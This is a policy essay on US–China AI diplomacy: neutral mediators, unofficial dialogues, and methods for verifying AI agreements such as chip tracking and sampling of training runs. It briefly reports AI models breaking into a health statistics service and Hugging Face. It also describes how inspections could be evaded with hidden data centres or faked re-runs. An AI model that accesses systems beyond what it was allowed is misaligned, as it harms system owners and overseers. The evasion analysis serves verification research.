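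Hosting talks didn't give Switzerland much influence over its guests. In August 2025 Trump put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, among the highest rates for any country, and Switzerland had to negotiate for months to bring it down to 15 per cent.

Geneva has less of a record with AI. It hosted the US–China talks of May 2024 and will host the fifth international summit on AI governance on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva until 2025, to help shape the summit and its possible results.

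The summit will include governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, so it is a poor place to negotiate limits on frontier models. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, but only China signed in Paris in 2025. Geneva may be most useful in 2027 as a place for the two countries to talk privately, since their officials would already be in the city and nobody would have to explain why they were meeting. Gianotti's office could also ask both governments beforehand to match their delegations, which they failed to do in 2024.

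### Swiss neutrality since 2022

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. That August it offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, but Russia refused. The Russian foreign ministry said this was because Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state" (DW, *Moscow*, 2022). In September 2026 Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko said that practically nothing remained of traditional Swiss neutrality, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. He also ruled out Switzerland as a venue for talks on Ukraine.

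Russia has not always acted on this view. In February 2026 its negotiators went to Geneva for talks with Ukraine and the United States, which Cassis formally opened (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine, Russia begin new peace talks in Geneva*). Switzerland also still represents Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, as it has since 2009. Russia seems to keep the Swiss services it needs and to question Swiss neutrality when it wants to turn one down. The sanctions gave it that excuse, so they did some damage, but less than Russian officials claim.

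China has shown little sign of sharing this complaint. More than three years after the sanctions, Wang still called Switzerland "a neutral country", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with Swiss Federal Councillor and Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis* (2025). China stayed away from a Swiss summit on Ukraine in June 2024, but it objected to Russia's absence, not to the host. China also has reasons to be satisfied with Switzerland, which has a free trade agreement with it and has not adopted the sanctions that the EU imposed on Chinese officials in 2021 over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

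The precedent could still worry Chinese officials. If China attacked Taiwan and the EU responded with sanctions, Switzerland might adopt them too, and Beijing would lose its intermediary just when it most needed one. In Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group suggests that the Russian case may have raised Iranian fears of having money frozen in Switzerland.

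Washington could have the opposite worry. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Switzerland Hold the 4th Round of Foreign Ministers' Strategic Dialogue* (2025) reports that Cassis "warmly welcomes" Xi's Global Governance Initiative, and that the two countries want to cooperate more on AI. This is China's account and probably makes Cassis sound keener than he was, but American officials who reject global governance of AI would still dislike it.

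### Norway in Oslo, Sri Lanka and Colombia

Norway volunteered to mediate in what became its most famous success. In 1992, official talks in Washington between Israel and the Palestinians had stalled, and Israel would not deal openly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute, proposed secret talks to an Israeli politician. Two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials at a manor house south of Oslo in January 1993. Israel could deny involvement until it sent a senior official in May.

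Norway paid for the 1993 meetings between Israel and the PLO, kept them secret and usually stayed out of the negotiating room. Near the end, its foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, spent most of a night on the telephone, relaying wording between the Israeli foreign minister and the PLO leadership in Tunis. The two sides signed an agreement in Washington that September. It put off the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees and borders, and allowed arbitration of disputes only if both sides consented. The deadline for a final settlement passed in 1999, and a Palestinian uprising began the next year.

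The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage argues that Norway could not change Israel's position, so it mostly persuaded the PLO to accept what Israel would offer. If she is right, the method depended on one side being much weaker. It would be of little use with the United States and China, since neither would agree to be the side that gives way.

In Sri Lanka, both the government and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, asked for Norway's help. Norwegian diplomats carried drafts between the two sides, whose leaders separately signed a ceasefire in February 2002. Norway also led a mission of about 60 unarmed Nordic monitors. By the spring of 2007, the monitors had recorded more than 3,800 violations by the Tigers and about 350 by the government.

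Foreign donors pledged $4.5 billion in 2003 and tied the money to progress in the talks, but the Tigers had already walked out. After the EU listed the Tigers as terrorists in 2006, the Tigers demanded that monitors from EU countries leave, and the monitoring mission lost more than half its staff. The government ended the ceasefire in January 2008 and destroyed the Tigers in May 2009. A United Nations panel later found that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the last months of the war.

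Mediation turned out better in Colombia. In 2012 the government and the FARC, the country's largest rebel army, chose Norway and Cuba as "guarantors" of their peace talks. Diplomats from the two countries sat in on the talks, witnessed what each side had agreed and helped when negotiations stalled, but despite the title, neither country promised to punish a breach. The FARC trusted communist Cuba and the government was comfortable with Norway, so the pair resembled the balanced teams that did well in Menninga's study of civil wars.

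The Colombian government and the FARC signed a peace agreement in September 2016. Voters narrowly rejected it a week later, and Colombia's congress approved a revised version in November. In 2017 United Nations observers collected nearly 9,000 weapons, and the FARC became a political party. Unknown attackers and rival armed groups have since killed more than 400 former fighters. In 2019 the FARC's chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, announced a return to arms, but most former fighters did not rejoin the war.

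### Why signatures were easier to get than compliance

Norway's patience and money helped at the stage when talking was politically dangerous. Participants in a secret meeting risk little if it fails, provided a small country pays for it and never mentions it. Norway could also wait years for the moment when both sides preferred a deal, which a great power facing an election often can't do. But an agreement survives only if both sides still prefer it years after signing, and Norway had much less influence over that.

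In Sri Lanka, the monitors were very likely to detect cheating, but there was almost no penalty for it, so the commitment problem remained. The donors meant the threat of losing their money to serve as a penalty, but the Tigers were willing to forgo the money, and the government found other backers, including China, which sold it weapons.

The monitors also put Norway in an awkward position. Each ruling against the Tigers made it harder for Norwegian diplomats to persuade them to return to the talks, and many Sri Lankans who opposed the ceasefire thought Norway was covering up for the Tigers. In Colombia the United Nations monitored compliance, so Norway did not have to accuse anyone.

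The FARC's main promise, to disarm, was also easier to enforce than the Tigers' ceasefire. Once the FARC had given up its weapons, going back to war was difficult, whereas the Tigers could resume fighting at any time. An AI agreement to delay risky releases would be more like the ceasefire, because each new model would be a new temptation to break it. Including some steps that are hard to reverse, such as telling the other government how a dangerous failure happened, would help.

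Norway's skill may explain only a small part of the difference between the outcomes in Colombia and Sri Lanka. Colombia's army had already weakened the FARC badly by 2012, while in 2002 the Tamil Tigers still controlled much of northern Sri Lanka and thought they could win.

### Norway's position between Washington and Beijing

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government has no say in its choices. China still retaliated against the government by freezing political contacts and trade talks and obstructing imports of Norwegian salmon. Relations returned to normal only in December 2016, after Norway declared that it would not support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

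China froze relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which is independent of the government, gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Norway could not have mediated anything involving China during that time. The two countries now get on reasonably well, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, met Xi Jinping in Beijing in 2024. But the committee announces the prize every October, and another award could cause the same problem. The prize has also caused trouble with Washington. In January 2026 Trump complained in a message to Støre that Norway had not given it to him.

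Norway is also a founding member of NATO, which has called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine. When the Biden administration limited chip exports worldwide in January 2025, it put Norway among the 18 close partners that could buy freely and left Switzerland out. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but it shows that Washington saw Norway as a closer partner than Switzerland. Beijing would see Norway as mildly biased toward the United States. This could make Norway useful as the mediator closer to the United States in a pair, if it knew enough about Chinese AI.

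Both countries have a financial interest of their own. Norway's state wealth fund owns a large stake in Nvidia, and the Swiss central bank also holds American technology shares.

### Which jobs each country could do

Switzerland has hosted governments far stronger than itself, including the United States and China. It has also carried messages for the United States during crises, but to Cuba and Iran, which were not great powers. The Cuban airlift suggests that a good Swiss ambassador can work out terms when both sides want a deal and one of them supplies instructions. Switzerland has not written a compromise between great powers, and it has never had the means to guarantee one.

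Norway's three main cases were all between a government and an armed movement, so they do not show that it can do any of the five jobs between two stronger states. In those disputes it hosted talks, carried messages and helped with wording, often very well. Its monitors in Sri Lanka did their checking competently, but their findings had no consequences.

Both countries have some experience closer to technical verification. Switzerland helped Russia and Georgia agree on customs monitoring and sits on the commission that supervises the Korean armistice, and Norway has worked with Britain on ways to confirm that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled. But as the AI talks stand, modest requests make more sense. Washington and Beijing could ask Switzerland to prepare a backup to the incident channel while relations are good enough to agree on how it would work. Norway could pay for quiet meetings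 between American and Chinese researchers, preferably outside Oslo, the way it started with two academics in 1993.

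## Whether unofficial dialogues lead to official commitments

The Oslo talks of 1993 began with two Israeli academics who could not make promises for their government. Diplomats call this Track II, meaning unofficial talks between experts, scientists or former officials of rival states, or Track 1.5 if serving officials also attend. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

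R. David Edelman, a former American official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has taken part in an unofficial dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he argues that such talks let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". A compromise suggested by a diplomat is an offer, but both governments can disown one suggested by a professor. Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one problem. Edelman claims that outsiders may bring better ideas than diplomats, but not that they have better access.

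### From a shared word to an official text

An idea has to get through several stages before it becomes a commitment. A group that met in Thailand in May 2024 illustrates most of these stages. Its members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre.

The participants began by defining their terms. Shanahan told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. They then played out hypothetical scenarios. In one, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because its algorithm malfunctioned, and the participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident.

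That led them to draft standards for investigating such accidents, including how one country could trust the other to keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was fixed. The American members met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to report back afterwards. One member described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". In China, professors often keep officials informed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas who often advise Communist Party leaders.

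Finally, an official has to adopt the idea and defend it as government policy. If agreeing on terms, drafting a text, reaching an adviser and persuading the government each had a 60 per cent chance of success, about 13 per cent of ideas would complete all four steps. Those ideas would also be hard to trace, because governments seldom credit the professors who proposed them.

### Pugwash and the sealed stations

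In 1962 the nuclear test ban talks were stuck on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Pugwash, which had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957, held a conference in London that September. American and Soviet scientists there jointly suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". The host country would install them, so no foreigners would have to live there. An international body would examine the instruments and their recordings, and the seals would show any tampering. Better recordings from inside the Soviet Union would leave fewer tremors unexplained, so inspectors would have fewer reasons to visit.

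The Soviet government took up the Pugwash idea within three months. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations on Soviet territory, together with two or three inspections a year. The Americans regarded the stations as a useful addition to inspections but not a replacement. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so nobody built them. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union accepted ten sealed stations in principle as part of a complete test ban, but those talks lapsed and the offer again did not become a commitment.

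Dated documents establish the order of events, and the Soviet position had not included sealed stations before the Pugwash conference in London. An American government panel had already proposed unmanned stations in 1959, but Soviet scientists first put their names to the idea at the conference.

The main evidence for how the idea got from those scientists to Khrushchev is what participants said later. The idea may even have gone from the government to the scientists, and the documents would look the same if it had. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, and a government that already liked the idea could have used them to test the American reaction.

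Khrushchev's letter also shows that the two sides in an informal talk can later disagree about what was said. He wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four inspections a year would be enough, but Dean said the only numbers he had mentioned were eight to ten. This happened between professional diplomats, so it could also happen between professors in an unofficial dialogue.

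Pugwash often gets credit for much more than the sealed stations. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* links its work to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and notes that it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash scientists discussed all these subjects, but governments had their own experts and their own reasons for wanting the treaties, so it is hard to say how much the conferences added.

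### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three near the American site in Nevada. By July American seismologists were running privately funded instruments in Kazakhstan.

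This project put equipment in the ground under its own agreement, without having to wait for either government to adopt a text. It showed that Moscow would let American monitors work near one of its most secret places, which many people in Washington had doubted. But the Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, so at first there were none to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

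The effect on official policy is less clear. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and a 1990 protocol provided for such measurements under a treaty the two had signed in 1974. The NRDC's stations may have made these measurements easier to accept. However, the Reagan administration preferred a different technique, which used a cable buried close to the bomb, and made that technique the centre of the 1988 experiment. Gorbachev had also publicly offered on-site inspection in January 1986, four months before the NRDC signed an agreement.

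Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and was a vice-president of the Academy, made the project possible. The account of how he overcame the Soviet military's objections comes mostly from him and his American partners. The NRDC had no comparable ally in the Reagan administration, which opposed a test ban. It managed without such an ally because the Soviet leadership could admit the Americans on its own. An AI dialogue with good access only in Beijing could likewise lead to a step that China can take alone, such as inviting foreign researchers to watch a safety test.

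### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the nuclear statement

The series Edelman attends is the best documented US–China dialogue on AI. It grew out of a conference at Tsinghua University in July 2019, where people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who then chaired Tsinghua's security centre. The first round followed in October. Funding has come from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which was founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

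Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, described its early years in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The group published nothing for the first few years. Before meeting, the two sides exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were among the group's most useful work. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners itself. A competent memo from the rival weakens that reason.

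The group also played war games with Americans and Chinese on the same team. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which either country could have caused the accident. The scenarios were also informative because each side tended to propose the dangers that worried it most.

Its main published output is a glossary, now spanning three reports. The glossary compares the terms published by each government's agencies, without settling on common definitions, so that an official can see where a word such as "autonomy" means different things. This is modest work, though the five nuclear powers took ten years over a similar glossary of nuclear terms.

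The largest claim for the dialogue concerns the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, said two months later that the experts had agreed on this point and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed it, but he did not say that the experts' agreement had led to the leaders' statement. Forrest went further, telling the same audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

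The dates give Kahl some support. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official Geneva talks of May 2024, recorded the experts' shared view that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Forrest's version is less convincing because the glossary came out in August 2024, after the experts had agreed on the principle, and the first six terms they discussed included "lethality" and "unmanned systems" but nothing specifically nuclear.

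Officials could also have reached the statement without help from unofficial dialogues. The United States had adopted the same principle in its nuclear policy in 2022, so the Americans did not need to be persuaded. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentions a government working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the official Geneva talks, although Singer thinks those talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

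No public Chinese document seems to explain what persuaded Beijing. The Tsinghua experts may well have helped, but they don't claim to have. In the June 2026 report, Sun Chenghao traces the statement to the official talks and the leaders' meeting, and describes Track II as a "supplementary channel". The dialogue probably made the principle familiar to people who advise the Chinese government, but the evidence doesn't show that the statement depended on the dialogue.

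### Five meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers instead of security specialists. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. It began within the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Packard Foundation is one funder, and its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

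The group publishes a statement after each meeting. The second meeting, in Beijing, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed things no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. It also proposed an international body that might one day make market access depend on compliance. A fourth statement followed in Shanghai in 2025.

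The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with nearer-term dangers. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's warning that people with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. It calls for these rules to be set out in "a legal compact", not only in voluntary promises.

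A month after the London meeting, Bessent described the new official dialogue as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which was also the scientists' main concern. This is weak evidence that their declaration influenced him, because he had other reasons to worry. New models had by then found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he was already warning American banks about attacks.

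IDAIS and similar meetings have probably had more effect inside China. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, found that international statements and summits helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject there. In February 2025 a group of well-connected experts, including Yao and Fu Ying, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But its main job was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of testing models. The government may have supported it more to gain a seat at international meetings than out of fear of catastrophe.

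Some of these ideas have come close to China's top leadership. *Special Edition*, an account of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning warned the conference about losing control of AI that improves itself. Zheng had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April. The scientists' Beijing statement contains the same concern, though Zheng could easily have come to it independently.

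### Company staff in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported two private meetings held in Geneva in July and October 2023. Staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* names the convener as the Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in armed conflicts, and notes that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. It is unclear who paid for the meetings.

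A participant said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials before the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The participants wanted to find a scientific path to developing advanced AI safely, but the meetings seem to have produced no published text. Biden and Xi agreed to official AI talks a month after the second meeting. There is no sign that the meetings led to that agreement, and an unnamed member of the group that met in Thailand credits Track II talks in general with putting AI on the presidents' agenda.

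The absence of Chinese companies was a serious weakness. An American engineer could go home and change a testing procedure, but the Chinese experts would first have had to persuade a company that had not taken part.

Industry has a bigger part in the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, run by the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations and the China-US Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, brought together former officials, academics and people from industry, with semiconductors on the agenda. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the result. A year later Bessent chose the committee as the audience for his speech on what the official AI talks should cover. The organisers can evidently get a senior official's attention, but his choice of audience doesn't show whether he used their recommendations.

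### Who gets the credit

Most claims of success come from people who took part in the dialogues or paid for them. They may be right, since they know things that outsiders don't. But they are more likely to remember the proposals that governments adopted than the ones that governments didn't. And because a dozen dialogues recommend similar measures, several groups can claim credit when governments adopt one.

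A government's adoption of a group's proposal is much better evidence of the group's influence if the proposal was unusual than if it was obvious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the group's work reached the officials who mattered. Governments might adopt an obvious proposal 80 per cent of the time with the group's help and 60 per cent of the time without it, so adoption raises the chance that the group reached the officials to only 36 per cent. They might adopt a very unusual proposal 20 per cent of the time with help and 2 per cent without, so adoption raises the chance to 81 per cent. For the same reason, the sealed stations are better evidence than the nuclear statement.

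By this test, there is little evidence so far that the AI dialogues have influenced official commitments. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September was an obvious idea. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, called for communication on AI incidents. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published shortly before the agreement, suggested starting with designated contact points in each government. But others had been asking for an AI hotline since at least 2024, and the American government proposed the alert system itself. The more unusual proposals, such as joint standards for investigating weapons accidents or a legal trigger for delaying a release, have not appeared in any official US–China text.

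Organisers could make their influence easier to judge by depositing their proposals with an archive before official talks begin and publishing them years later, including those that failed. Historians could then compare the proposals with government records, as they can with Khrushchev's letter.

### Candour, access and spying

Critics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. When a journalist asked the Brookings–Tsinghua panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider then pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. The Chinese experts do disagree with one another on less sensitive subjects. At the same event, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed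 they would.

A participant who repeats the official line can still be useful for learning what Beijing might accept. A professor who stays close to official thinking may be a better guide to that than a more independent one. But the professor, like a diplomat, could claim that China is resolved whether or not it is, so the claim would be weak evidence.

The Americans have the opposite problem, because they can speak freely but may have nobody in government to report to. Kahl served under Biden, but Bessent's Treasury has led the current talks. Former colleagues who might listen informally tend to leave when a new president takes office. Even a friendly administration may not use much of what it hears. By May 2024 the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than four years, yet Ryan Hass of Brookings calls that month's official talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with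 different expectations of the agenda. An unofficial group could have helped prepare that agenda.

Participants may also lose touch with what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II work to rate twelve topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of progress. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic. A survey of thirteen people, drawn mainly from Kimmel's own contacts, can't settle the matter, and the former officials may be too pessimistic after years of failed talks. Still, a group drafting terms for officials would benefit from including someone who has had to negotiate with China.

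Both governments can use these meetings to collect intelligence. One American in the Thailand group assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to gather information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach the leadership faster. That helps when the Americans want Beijing to hear a message, but it is more worrying when participants know how an unreleased model works. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that participants could spread dangerous techniques or reveal how advanced their country's systems are, and recommends choosing topics that carry little risk of either.

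More technical participation is often proposed as a way to improve unofficial talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls for more scientists and technical experts, and an article in China-US Focus complains that most participants come from foreign policy and the military. Former diplomats can't write tests for frontier models, but the engineers who can are also the people who could reveal the most sensitive information. Organisers could ask these engineers to work on how to report incidents or investigate accidents, which requires technical knowledge but not the details of any company's newest model.

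## Whether an outside body could check AI commitments

Persuasion can get two governments to sign an AI agreement, but it doesn't remove any incentive to break it. If a government would gain 6 units from breaking a promise and lose 20 if caught, it has reason to keep the promise only when the chance of getting caught is above 30 per cent. An outside body can raise that chance only by inspecting things each government has good reasons to hide.

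### The evidence for four commitments

The United States and China have agreed to versions of two of the commitments below and have discussed testing models before release, but neither has offered to limit training.

| Commitment | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it | What a checker might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Logs of what the system did, and accounts from anyone it harmed | AI companies, cloud providers and victims | Unrepaired security flaws and the abilities of unreleased models |
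| Testing models before release | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the released one | AI companies and government testers | The model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its dangerous abilities and the test questions |
| Limiting large training runs | Chip counts, electricity use and records of computing jobs | Data-centre operators, chipmakers and power companies | Training methods, data, and the size and location of data centres |
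| Keeping humans in major military decisions | Weapons software, orders, and logs from exercises and operations | The armed forces | How, and how fast, a country would fight |

Companies hold most of the evidence for the first three. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that this is the main difference from nuclear arms control, where governments owned the missiles they made promises about. American companies show their models to the government voluntarily, and some of this year's hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them. So Washington would need a legal right to the evidence before China could verify American commitments. Beijing already requires its developers to register and test their systems, so it can probably see more of the evidence. But outsiders have fewer court cases, leaks and press reports to compare with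 what Beijing tells them.

The military commitment is the hardest to check. An inspector could watch an exercise in which an officer approves every strike, but a software update could remove that step the next day. As a more limited check, the armed forces could give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of their weapons logs each day. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the logs' contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. After a disputed strike, the armed forces would hand over that day's log, and the code would show whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether it was accurate to begin with.

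### What the incident channel still lacks

An outside body would have trouble checking a commitment to report incidents, even though it looks like the easiest commitment, because a month without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that a failure was concealed. The two governments also still have no public threshold for what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they have not said who would staff the alert channel or what either side should do after an alert.

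The threshold matters because real cases are often ambiguous. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The United States might not have to tell China about such a case if the threshold depended on harm, but it probably would if the threshold depended on what the model had managed to do. A month later a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese companies also publish their models on that platform, so China would have a clearer claim to a warning.

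Whether anyone answers a call in a crisis depends on staffing. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An AI emergency could leave even less time. Experts from an unofficial US–China dialogue warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

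Al-Sayed considers as a model the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff exchange short, formatted messages around the clock. Using a similar format for AI alerts would make Washington and Beijing decide in advance what an alert has to contain. But staff at the nuclear centres pass on information that their own governments produced, while an official handling AI alerts would first have to get the facts from a company, perhaps outside working hours.

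The rules for what follows an alert could be short. The sender could promise to preserve the logs, say whether the system is still running, and answer questions within a fixed number of hours.

An outside body could help with incident reporting without seeing any secrets. It could keep time-stamped copies of the alerts, call the line every week to make sure someone answers, and compare the alerts with incidents that companies and victims later disclose. If a disclosed incident met the agreed definition and no alert had gone out, the government that should have sent one would have to explain why it didn't. But companies might then disclose less.

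### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Researchers have worked out far more detailed methods for checking how companies train AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the work into four questions:

- Did the computing work that a company declares happen as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the company's known data centres do any other large job as well?
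- Does anyone have a data centre that inspectors don't know about?

If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations under three of these headings and 10 per cent under the fourth, a careful cheat would choose the fourth, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would be about 10 per cent.

Answering the last question requires an inventory of AI chips, starting at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which firms document each time components are transferred or stored. Inspectors would visit the factories, audit stocks, install cameras and interview employees. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this tracking is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need.

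Chips that already exist are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find the larger data centres by their cooling equipment. This works well down to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10 megawatts of power. Smaller sites are harder to identify because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if its owner is deliberately hiding it.

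That gap matters more when the limit on training is strict. Suppose each hidden chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100. The strictest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 hidden chips would pass it in three days. The loosest limit bans runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips almost eight years. A loose limit is therefore much easier to check, but it will no longer be enough if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

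### Sampling declared work

Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating parts of it rather than the whole training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. During training, a company would save copies of its model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between them. The inspectors would choose intervals at random, start from the copy saved at the beginning of each, run the declared code on chips they trust, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

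Suppose a company conceals a forbidden training run by recording it as ordinary work, which puts 20 false entries into its records. Inspectors re-run each entry with probability *s*. If a re-run always exposes a false entry, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰

The last column of the table below assumes the company is better at faking, so a re-run exposes a false entry only half the time.

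| Share of declared work sampled | Chance of detection if every re-run exposes a false entry | Chance if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
| 2% | 33% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 88% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% | 88% |

For the government that would gain 6 by cheating and lose 20 if caught, a 2 per cent sample is just enough to make honesty the better choice. Larger violations are easier to catch. With 100 false entries instead of 20, even a 1 per cent sample would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

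These numbers rest on two generous assumptions. The first is that each re-run has an independent chance of catching the company. A company with a reliable way to fake results would pass every time, and Baker and colleagues accept that such fakes may be possible and that countering them requires further tests. The second is that the company records the forbidden run under a false name. If it leaves the run out, inspectors could re-run everything it declared and find nothing wrong.

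Power meters can help find work that a company did not report. Training makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall in a regular pattern, unlike inference (running a finished model). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector that needs at least two readings a second. Against most attempts at disguise, it recognised training in at least three-quarters of the five-minute periods examined, so a run lasting weeks would almost certainly be caught. But in 25 cases, the test for long runs would not have raised an alarm however long monitoring continued. The disguises that hampered detection also made training slower or less effective.

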